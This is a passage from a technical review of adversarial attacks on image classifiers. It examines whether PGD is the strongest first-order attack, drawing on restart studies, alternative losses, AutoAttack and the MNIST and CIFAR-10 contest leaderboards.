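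*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger effect on another PGD-trained MNIST network, tested on 1,000 images. A 200-step attack with large steps left 92.7% accuracy from one start and 88.0% from 10,000 starts. The paper also plots the final losses of all 10,000 runs on individual images for a network trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that penalizes differences between the scores for pairs of unaltered images. For some images, the attack needed a good starting point to reach a loss above 2.30, which guarantees misclassification because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and another of the ten classes must have a higher one. Such images fit the conjecture's caveat. However, this defence distorts the loss surface and gave almost no real robustness, so the plots show that rare maxima can occur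 in a trained network but don't establish that they are common in PGD-trained ones.

Results on CIFAR-10 show that PGD can seem to have converged when more steps are added, yet still miss better maxima. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a longer attack, with 100 steps and no restarts, lowered the accuracy of an adversarially pre-trained network only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Mosbach then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Extra steps bring a run closer to the local maximum it is already approaching, so finding a different one may take a new start.

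### Starting points that look different but score alike

Even many uniform random starts hardly explore the perturbation set in terms of the network's output, although each start changes every pixel. Let $g$ be the gradient of one class's score. The effects of random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, so to a first approximation a uniform start typically changes that score by only $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$, compared with $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$ for an attack that chooses every sign correctly. If all entries of $g$ have the same size, the random change is $1/\sqrt{3d}$ of the directed one, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this is 1/96, or about 1%.

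Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much the class scores of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network vary across random starts. They drew 10 uniform starts around each of 100 images and computed the average distance between the resulting lists of class scores, which was 0.38. Two steps of PGD from each start raised it only to 0.43, so the scores were still nearly the same. This suggests that the histograms may be narrow because the runs mostly head for the same wrong class, even if they differ pixel by pixel, as the near-right angles imply.

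Their remedy, output-diversified initialization, spends the first few gradients on spreading out the starting points:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, giving a list $w$.
2. Start from a random point in the perturbation set and take two steps of size $\varepsilon$ that raise the weighted sum of scores $w^\top z(x)$, projecting back into the set after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x_k}\, w^\top z(x_k)\big)\right).$$

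3. Run PGD as usual from the point reached, and draw new weights for the next restart.

One restart might begin where "truck" has an unusually high score and the next where "frog" does. On the same network, the average distance between score lists rose from 0.38 to 6.41.

Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two kinds of start using equal computation, with two fewer PGD steps after their initialization to offset the computation it required. Each attack had 20 restarts and used the margin rather than cross-entropy as the loss. Their initialization lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the contest's CIFAR-10 network, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on the MNIST network.

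Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may reflect a weak baseline, since Gowal and colleagues had already brought that network's accuracy down to 45.18% with a tuned PGD attack of 20 steps and 10 restarts. Still, they needed 180,000 gradient computations per image to bring it down to 44.51% with tuned PGD, and the attack with diversified starts got slightly lower with 400. That difference in computation is a serious problem for a claim that PGD is the best first-order attack, but the difference in accuracy is only a small one. Even after Tashiro and colleagues tuned their attack and gave it 3,000 gradients, it ended at 44.00%, half a point below the large PGD attack.

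Gowal and colleagues found more direct evidence that restarts can stop helping before PGD has found all the errors. On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, adding more restarts to ordinary PGD was ineffective, but aiming each run at a particular wrong class found further errors with the same amount of computation. On the contest network, with 180,000 gradients for each attack, the targeted runs reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. They suggest that on some images a random start has little chance of leading to the error, as in their one-dimensional example.

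It is less clear why diversified starts barely help on MNIST, where ordinary restarts matter a good deal. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network has fewer non-linear transformations, so differences between inputs carry over better to its outputs. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Gowal and colleagues, who compared gradients at points around test images and concluded that the MNIST network is much less linear there than the CIFAR-10 networks. Perhaps the loss surface around an MNIST image is so uneven that uniform starts already lead to varied maxima, whereas on CIFAR-10 the runs have to be directed towards different classes, but neither paper tests this.

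Tashiro and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the original histogram one, with 100 runs per method on one CIFAR-10 image. The final losses varied more when the starting points were diversified. A single image is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the narrow histograms were partly due to the choice of starting points as well as to the loss surface.

The effect can be much larger on other defences. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six recently published ones at radius 8/255. Increasing the number of uniform starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Diversifying the 20 starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points and changed the ranking of the defences. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 59.69% with one start, 56.49% with 20 uniform starts and 39.52% with 20 diversified starts. Judging that network by how well PGD's restarts agreed would have overestimated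 its robustness by 17 points.

### Attack paths and the loss surface during training

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, found the same levelling-off as in the 20-run curves. It recorded complete 20-step PGD runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, for an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, at radii 0.1 and 0.2. On 3,000 correctly classified images per network, the average loss levelled off before the last step. This supports using 20 steps for these networks, but a flat curve shows only that PGD has stopped increasing the loss.

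The study's main argument is that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but its evidence compares losses at one radius with accuracies at another. The two robust networks ended with similar average losses at radius 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440) and very different accuracies under attack at radius 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). At radius 0.1 their accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar loss curves.

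Its measurements of gradient direction are more useful here. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 on the network trained at radius 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2 (1 means the direction didn't change). When the direction changes that quickly, a run's starting point is more likely to affect where it ends, which would fit with restarts being important on MNIST at radius 0.3. But the study recorded only one start per image, so its data can't be used to test this directly. It also used a single small architecture and no attack stronger than PGD with three restarts.

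Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied a different surface, namely how the worst-case loss varies with the network's weights. For a network whose loss is smooth, they proved that the gradients of the worst-case loss $L_\varepsilon$ at two sets of weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x},$$

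where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how quickly the ordinary gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The last term remains even when the two sets of weights are almost identical. A tiny update can switch the worst perturbation from one place in the perturbation set to another, and the training gradient then jumps.

They looked for such switches on CIFAR-10 by moving a network's weights slightly in two opposite directions and running PGD on both versions. Along random directions, PGD found similar perturbations for the two versions. Along the direction in which the loss curved most sharply, the perturbations differed much more. Mądry and colleagues described many separate peaks of nearly equal height, which would help explain this, since a small change in the weights could change which peak is highest.

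Liu and colleagues assume that PGD estimates the inner maximum well, but their own evaluation gives some reason to doubt this. Their standard CIFAR-10 network misclassified 55.00% of test images under 10 steps of PGD and 54.97% under 100 steps, so the attack appeared to have converged. But a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size raised the error rate to 57.26%, also with 100 steps and the same cross-entropy loss. The gap was wider on MNIST at radius 0.4, where the error rate was 10.86% under ordinary 100-step PGD and 15.18% under the version that adjusts its step size.

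## Whether a higher loss means a misclassified input

PGD could miss adversarial examples even if it always found the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the network's prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

### Maximizing an upper bound

A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Let $e(\delta)$ be 1 if the network gets $x+\delta$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

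$$e(\delta) \le \frac{L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}{\log 2}.$$

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that PGD therefore maximizes an upper bound on the error. Pushing an upper bound down far enough forces the error down, but pushing it up need not produce an error, even at the global maximum. They illustrate this with two possible outputs, which look like this for ten classes:

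| Output | Correct class | Other classes | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | one at 0.09, eight at 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | one at 0.51, the rest near 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

A perfect maximizer of cross-entropy picks A and misses the error.

Robey and colleagues add that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the answer is still correct, but this requires the number of classes to grow with the loss. With $K$ classes, the loss of a correct answer is at most $\log K$. For ten classes this limit is 2.30, and only losses between 0.69 and 2.30 can belong to either a correct or an incorrect answer. For 1,000 classes the upper limit rises to 6.91, and for two classes this ambiguous range disappears.

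Outputs A and B might never both be available around the same image. Robey and colleagues also work through a case in which the attacker can choose between two such outputs. A linear classifier takes two input values and gives its three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at the perturbation $(0, 0.8)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss there is 0.97, but the classifier is still correct. At $(0.57, 0.57)$ the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. The first perturbation uses the whole distance to lower the correct class's score. To cause an error, the attacker has to use part of the distance to raise one wrong class's score, which lowers the other wrong class's score and keeps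 the loss below its maximum.

The same thing happens in trained networks. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image at radius 8/255. The attack failed on the first, where the correct class has a probability of 30.25%, the runner-up has 20.24%, and the loss is 1.196. It succeeded on the second, where the correct class has 34.74%, another class has 57.45%, and the loss is only 1.057. We can't tell from one pair how common such cases are.

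There is a limit to how much damage the mismatch can do. If $m$ is the margin, then

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) \le L \le \log\left(1+(K-1)e^{-m}\right),$$

with the left side exact when one wrong class has all the remaining probability and the right side exact when the wrong classes share it equally. It follows that the margin at the highest-loss perturbation exceeds the lowest margin in the perturbation set by at most $\log(K-1)$, which is 2.2 for ten classes. If the attacker can put a wrong class more than 2.2 ahead of the correct one, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is an error too. So the objection matters for images on which the attacker can win only narrowly, at least if the search for the maximum is perfect.

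### One search for each wrong class

An attacker can instead minimize the margin itself, since a negative margin is by definition a misclassification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already compared seven objectives for an attacker and found that the best was three times better than the worst, cross-entropy.

But a single run on the margin may still chase a wrong class that can't win within the radius, as in the one-dimensional example of Gowal and colleagues. The attacker can avoid this by rewriting the problem:

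$$\max_{\delta\in S}\,\max_{j\neq y}\,\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big] = \max_{j\neq y}\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

To compute the right-hand side, the attacker searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. MultiTargeted, a targeted version of PGD by Gowal and colleagues, does this by aiming each restart at the next wrong class. BETA ("best targeted attack"), by Robey and colleagues, keeps one perturbation per wrong class, updates all of them at every step, and returns the one with the lowest margin. On the three-class example above, BETA finds the error that maximizing cross-entropy misses.

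Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack with one restart per wrong class if the network is linear across the perturbation set. Each difference $z_j - z_y$ is then a linear function on a convex set, so every local maximum is also a global one. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex but not linear, so a run can end on an inferior local maximum. They also tested ordinary PGD with two restarts on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. It found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when the input could be misclassified as either wrong class, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was possible. This is a problem for testing defences, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes that an attack can reach.

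Robey and colleagues prove that, for any network, the perturbation that maximizes these differences is an adversarial example whenever one exists. But this assumes that each search finds its global maximum. On a deep network the differences are not concave in $\delta$, so a search can still stop at a local maximum, even though the better objective closes the gap between loss and error. Gowal and colleagues construct non-convex examples in which ordinary PGD on the margin is more likely to succeed than MultiTargeted, and on the MNIST contest network ordinary PGD did slightly better for the same number of gradients. They attribute this to the network's non-linearity, which makes extra restarts more useful than extra targets.

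Running a separate search for each wrong class also multiplies the computation by $K-1$, or nine on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes, running all 999 searches is impractical, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only the wrong classes with the highest scores. On three ImageNet networks, two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

### Large scores and rounding errors

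Cross-entropy can fail for a purely numerical reason, even with two classes, where it ranks perturbations exactly as the margin does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, start from its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j,$$

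where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every coefficient is close to zero. Small coefficients alone would not hurt PGD in $\ell_\infty$, which uses only the signs of the gradient. The trouble comes from rounding. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, and the smallest positive one is about $10^{-45}$. Take a network with two classes and multiply its scores by 10 and by 100:

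| Score of correct class, wrong class | True probability of wrong class | Computed coefficient of $\nabla_x z_y$ | Computed coefficient of $\nabla_x z_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20, 0 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 200, 0 | $1\times10^{-87}$ | 0 | 0 |

All three networks assign the same class to every image, so they have the same adversarial examples. But in the second row, the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, so PGD follows only the wrong class's gradient. In the third row, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so PGD doesn't move.

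Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Without that correction, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, whereas AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

Rescaling the scores does not fully solve the problem. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a network's scores by factors from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{3}$ and found that its accuracy under PGD changed noticeably. Very small scores avoid the rounding, but they make cross-entropy approximately equal to $\log K - z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i z_i$. An attack that maximizes this quantity weights every wrong class equally, which worsens the mismatch between loss and error.

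Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but first divide the scores by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant when they compute the gradient. Scores of 200 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the coefficients become −0.27 and 0.27. They then multiply by a further factor, chosen to minimize a bound on the rounding error. This rescaling deals with the rounding, but an attack can still increase cross-entropy by raising the scores of several wrong classes at once.

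Croce and Hein replace the loss altogether, with the difference-of-logits ratio (logits are the class scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest score and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. The numerator is the margin, so the loss is positive only when the network makes an error. Adding a constant to all the scores changes neither difference, and multiplying the scores by a constant changes both in the same proportion. If the correct class scores 20 and the next two score 12 and 4, the ratio is −8/16, or −0.5, and it is still −0.5 when the scores are 200, 120 and 40. There are no exponentials to round to zero.

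In the version that aims at a particular class $t$, the numerator becomes $z_y - z_t$. With the original denominator, if $t$ were the third-highest class, the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a different denominator, the highest score minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

One comparison of the losses covered 43 networks from published $\ell_\infty$ defences. With the most successful setting of ordinary PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under the margin loss and 50.47% under the ratio. The last two averages are nearly equal, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

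### When one part of the margin dominates

An attack on the margin can make progress by raising the highest wrong-class score or lowering the correct class's score. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when the gradients for these two changes point in opposite directions and one is much larger. In its one-dimensional example, the attacker may move the input by up to 2 either way. The correct class's score falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's score rises gently to the left. The attack follows the steeper slope to +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the error at −2.

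To test for this in real networks, Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on each part of the margin separately. On a network with standard PGD training, attacking either part alone worked less well than attacking the whole margin, as expected. On four other adversarially trained networks, raising the wrong class's score alone worked better than attacking the whole margin, although it ignores the correct class's score.

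The margin decomposition attack targets one part of the margin for its first 20 steps and the whole margin for the other 80. It switches parts between restarts. One defence, adversarial interpolation training, kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD and 45.07% under margin decomposition. Some of that difference may come from step size, because margin decomposition began with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and PGD used steps of $\varepsilon/10$. On the standard PGD-trained network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by only 0.6 points.

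Ma and colleagues suspect label smoothing as one cause. This is a training method that replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a lower figure and spreads the remainder over the other classes. It encourages the network to give all the wrong classes similar scores, which also flattens those scores' gradients. They added it to PGD training and measured the result with both attacks:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
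|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD training with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Judged by PGD, label smoothing made the network almost 6 points more robust. The stronger attack found no gain.

Searching for each wrong class separately does not reliably solve this. Against adversarial interpolation training, which also uses label smoothing, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 66.30%, while an attack that combined the targeted ratio with a self-adjusting step size reduced it to 37.53%. Both objectives are positive exactly when the target class scores higher than the correct one, so MultiTargeted's search must have missed misclassified inputs for which its objective was positive.

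### What remains of the conjecture

All the attacks in this section except AutoAttack, which has a gradient-free component, use only values and gradients of functions of the class scores. They are first-order attacks, provided that the attacker may choose which loss to differentiate. (In the oracle model, the oracle has to answer queries about the attacker's loss and not just about cross-entropy.)

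The examples of Robey and colleagues don't contradict the literal conjecture, which is that other first-order attacks won't find much better maxima of the loss. A misclassified input with a lower cross-entropy is not a better maximum. But the examples do show that robustness doesn't follow from the conjecture. A perfect maximizer of cross-entropy fails to make the three-class linear classifier misclassify an input, while another first-order attack succeeds. PGD on cross-entropy is therefore not a universal first-order adversary in the sense that matters for security.

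A revised conjecture could specify PGD on a better objective, such as the score difference for each wrong class. A high loss would then mean misclassification by construction, so the argument would no longer need to assume it. The argument would still need its premises about local maxima and rival attacks. The result on adversarial interpolation training is evidence against the revised conjecture as a claim about every defence, but the conjecture could still hold for networks with standard PGD training, where the imbalance was small.

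The revision must also specify one loss and step rule. If "PGD" may mean whichever loss and step rule has worked best so far, no first-order attack could refute the conjecture. However, using only one loss can weaken the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy on some networks. It also found that switching from cross-entropy to the margin or ratio loss within a single run gave a stronger attack than using either loss alone.

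### Why the trainer may still use cross-entropy

The upper bound that misleads an attacker is useful to a defender. Averaging the inequality over images gives

$$\text{share of images with an adversarial example} \le \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\log 2},$$

where $\rho$ is the average worst-case cross-entropy from the min-max objective. If training brought $\rho$ down to 0.07, at most about 10% of images could have an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues accept cross-entropy for the outer minimization for this reason. They go too far, though, when they say that the usual min-max formulation leaves the defender without any guarantee, because a sufficiently low value of $\rho$ is one, as long as it reflects the true maxima and not just those that PGD found.

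The reply is weaker at the losses that hard datasets produce. Once $\rho$ exceeds 0.69, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. At such losses, the network with the lower loss can also be the less accurate one. For example, one network's worst case on every image might give the correct class 47% and a single wrong class 53%, so it is always wrong, with a loss of 0.76. Another network's worst case might give the correct class 40% and divide the rest equally among nine other classes. This network is always right, but its loss is 0.92, so a trainer who minimizes cross-entropy would prefer the first.

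For ordinary classification, minimizing a suitable surrogate loss provably leads to the lowest achievable error, given enough data and a flexible enough model. It is less settled whether this holds for attacked inputs. Robey and colleagues cite two papers claiming that no convex surrogate has the pointwise version of this property for linear models under attack, and a third that disputes it. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves similar guarantees for adversarial training, but for losses that add a smooth term to cross-entropy and its relatives, so those guarantees don't automatically apply to the objective Mądry and colleagues used.

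Robey and colleagues use both objectives in training. They find the perturbation with BETA, then minimize cross-entropy at that point. If the searches are exact, this cross-entropy also bounds the error from above, and the bound is tighter because it cannot exceed the worst-case cross-entropy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the benefit was small. At the best checkpoint from each training run, the network trained with 10-step PGD had 44.36% accuracy under a self-adjusting PGD attack, and the one trained with 10-step BETA had 44.32%. On unaltered images, the BETA network was 1.7 points more accurate.

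## How PGD-trained networks have fared against other attacks

Few people had tried anything other than PGD on a PGD-trained network when Mądry and colleagues published the universality conjecture in 2017. On CIFAR-10, they measured 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 46.8% when the attack maximized the Carlini-Wagner loss (the margin with its sign reversed) instead of cross-entropy, so the second attack was slightly weaker. This was a mild test because the two attacks used the same kind of update and differed mainly in their loss.

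### The public contests

Outsiders put the networks through harder tests. Madry and colleagues opened the MNIST contest in the summer of 2017, and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later invited attacks on a second network on the same terms. The weights were secret at first, so attackers had to develop their attacks on copies. The organizers released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, then kept leaderboards of attacks with full access to the networks. Because the weights are fixed, a lower score can only come from a stronger or longer attack.

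The MNIST leaderboard has the longer record. All its attacks may change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the accuracy covers all 10,000 test images:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | First-order attack on the score difference for the best target class | 88.85% |
| Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
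| Jan 2019 | Interval attacks | 88.59% |
| Jan 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| Feb 2019 | Interval attacks | 88.42% |
| Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| Oct 2019 | First-order attack with quantized gradients | 88.32% |
| Jan 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with output-diversified initialization | 88.13% |
| Feb 2020 (probably) | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% |
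| Oct 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

(The leaderboard dates the adaptive attack to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. 2020 was a leap year, and that date fits better, since two papers from late 2019 onwards claimed first place with weaker results.)

The first rival attack, in May 2018, lowered the network's accuracy to 0.77 percentage points below its accuracy under PGD. The next eleven entries lowered it by another 0.85 points in total, over more than three years. Together, the twelve attacks reduced the number of correctly classified images from 8,962 to 8,800.

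The CIFAR-10 leaderboard starts with accuracies of 47.04% under a single run of 20-step PGD and 47.76% under the same attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which lowered accuracy to 44.71%, 2.3 points below the single PGD run. Three days later Zheng also submitted PGD with ten restarts, which lowered accuracy to 45.21%, so restarting PGD was enough to achieve most of that gain.

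Three later papers reduced accuracy further. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reduced it to 44.51% with an attack known as FAB. Gowal and colleagues reached 44.03% by alternating MultiTargeted with ordinary runs on the margin loss, and Tashiro and colleagues reached 44.00% with a tuned attack that used diversified starts.

### How the leading attacks differ from PGD

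Most of the successful entries are modifications of PGD. Distributionally Adversarial Attack perturbs a batch of images together instead of one at a time. Liu and Tsang write out its update. For image $i$ in a batch of $M$ images, the attack replaces the gradient $g_i$ with

$$g_i + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[K(x_i,x_j)\,g_j + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a constant and $K$ measures how similar two images are. The first term in the brackets lets similar images share their gradients. The second pushes them apart, provided that $K$ falls with distance. The attack then takes the sign and projects, as PGD does. It computes one gradient per image per step, so it costs about as much as PGD and clearly belongs to the class of first-order attacks.

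Liu and Tsang's own entry changes the step rule. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, regardless of its gradient's size. Their attack scales the gradient so that its largest component has magnitude $b$, a whole number, then rounds every component to a whole number and raises any magnitude below 1 to 1, keeping the sign. The most influential pixels therefore reach their limits in one step. For example, with $b = 200$ and a step size of 0.01, a pixel with half the largest gradient would move by 1.0, so the projection stops it at the end of its interval, while a pixel with a tiny gradient moves by 0.01.

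Interval attacks depart further from PGD. They compute bounds on the network's output across a whole region around the current image, use the bounds to pick a promising area, and search that area with gradients. Computing the bounds requires the network's weights, so an interval attack that succeeds where PGD fails doesn't refute a claim about attackers who see only losses and gradients, though it does show that PGD overestimated the network's security.

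The 88.13% entry comes from *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020). The attack runs unchanged PGD from different starting points.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Contest entries show what experts can do to one network when they tune an attack for it. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has no settings to tune, so its results can be compared across many networks. It combines FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD.

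The versions of PGD set their own step size. Croce and Hein had three complaints about the ordinary attack: a fixed step is a poor choice even on easy problems, the loss levels off after a few steps however many are left, and the attack never checks whether it is making progress. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, works like this on a budget of 100 steps:

1. Start with a step of $2\varepsilon$, long enough for a pixel to cross its whole interval.
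2. At each step, compute where ordinary PGD would go next, move three-quarters of the way there, and add a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.
3. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, review progress. If the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review, halve the step size. Also halve it if the last review left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
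4. After each halving, return to the perturbation with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

For instance, the attack takes 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41, and halves its step size if 14 or fewer of them raised the loss. The large early steps explore the perturbation set, and the small late ones increase the loss further near the best point found. AutoAttack runs this procedure once on cross-entropy and nine times on the difference-of-logits ratio, targeting a different wrong class in each of those nine runs.

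FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and only afterwards checks whether it fits within the radius. At each step the attack treats the class scores as linear near the current image. Under that approximation, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a target class $t$ is

$$\frac{|z_y(x)-z_t(x)|}{\|\nabla z_y(x)-\nabla z_t(x)\|_1}.$$

If the two scores differ by 0.4 and the absolute entries of the gradient difference add up to 20, the boundary is about 0.02 away, inside a radius of 8/255 (0.031). The attack steps towards the boundary while staying close to the original image, then repeats the calculation from the new point. Because it records the smallest successful perturbation, one run gives the accuracy at every radius. AutoAttack uses nine target classes here too, because computing the gradients of all the scores would take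 too much computation on datasets with hundreds of classes.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the network, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it. For the two contest networks, Croce and Hein report:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
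|---|---|---|
| PGD, as first reported | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted ratio | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, three different gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other, and combining them with a gradient-free attack gains only another quarter of a point. This is roughly what the conjecture predicts. On MNIST, however, the gradient-free attack is the strongest of the four instead of the weakest, and all three gradient attacks are weaker than PGD with 50 restarts.

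That MNIST result counts against the conjecture more than it may seem. In the oracle model, an attack that only reads scores still counts as first-order. The budgets also happen to match: 5,000 queries for Square Attack, and 5,000 gradients for 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. With a cheaper kind of query, Square Attack lowered accuracy by a further point. (It also suggests that this network's gradients are a poor guide, which is a form of gradient masking.)

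### PGD-trained networks compared with other defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components from recent papers on defences. It found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Most of those papers had relied on PGD or weaker attacks.

Networks trained with PGD or similar methods lost much less. The original CIFAR-10 network lost 3.0 points, one from the Robustness library lost 4.0, and the adversarially pre-trained network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* lost 2.5. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, lost 3.4.

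The other defences fared worse, and some that had seemed stronger than PGD training proved weaker. Adversarial interpolation training's reported accuracy was 68.7%, more than 20 points above the original PGD-trained network. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, nearly eight points below that network. One of two networks from bilateral adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and an MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

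AutoAttack failed to bring only one network below its reported accuracy. Its designers had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, and their figure of 52.81% was within 0.03 points of AutoAttack's. PGD can therefore reach the same answer with enough computation, but few papers computed the 36,000 gradients per image that this test required.

The attacks that make up AutoAttack failed on different networks. Croce and Hein measured how far each one could fall short of the best attack on the same network. The shortfall reached 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but never exceeded 12 for Auto-PGD on the targeted ratio. The 89-point shortfall came from a defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and none under the targeted one. High accuracy under one gradient attack can therefore be almost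 no evidence of robustness when a network's training is unfamiliar.

### More computation or a better method

The fall from 47.04% to 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 contest network mixes two effects, because the later attacks were both cleverer and longer. Since Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary PGD at very large budgets, it is possible to separate them, at least roughly:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 contest network | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
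|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 200 | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts for each of nine classes | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| AutoAttack | about 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 44.04% |
| Tuned PGD from diversified starts | 3,000 | 44.00% |

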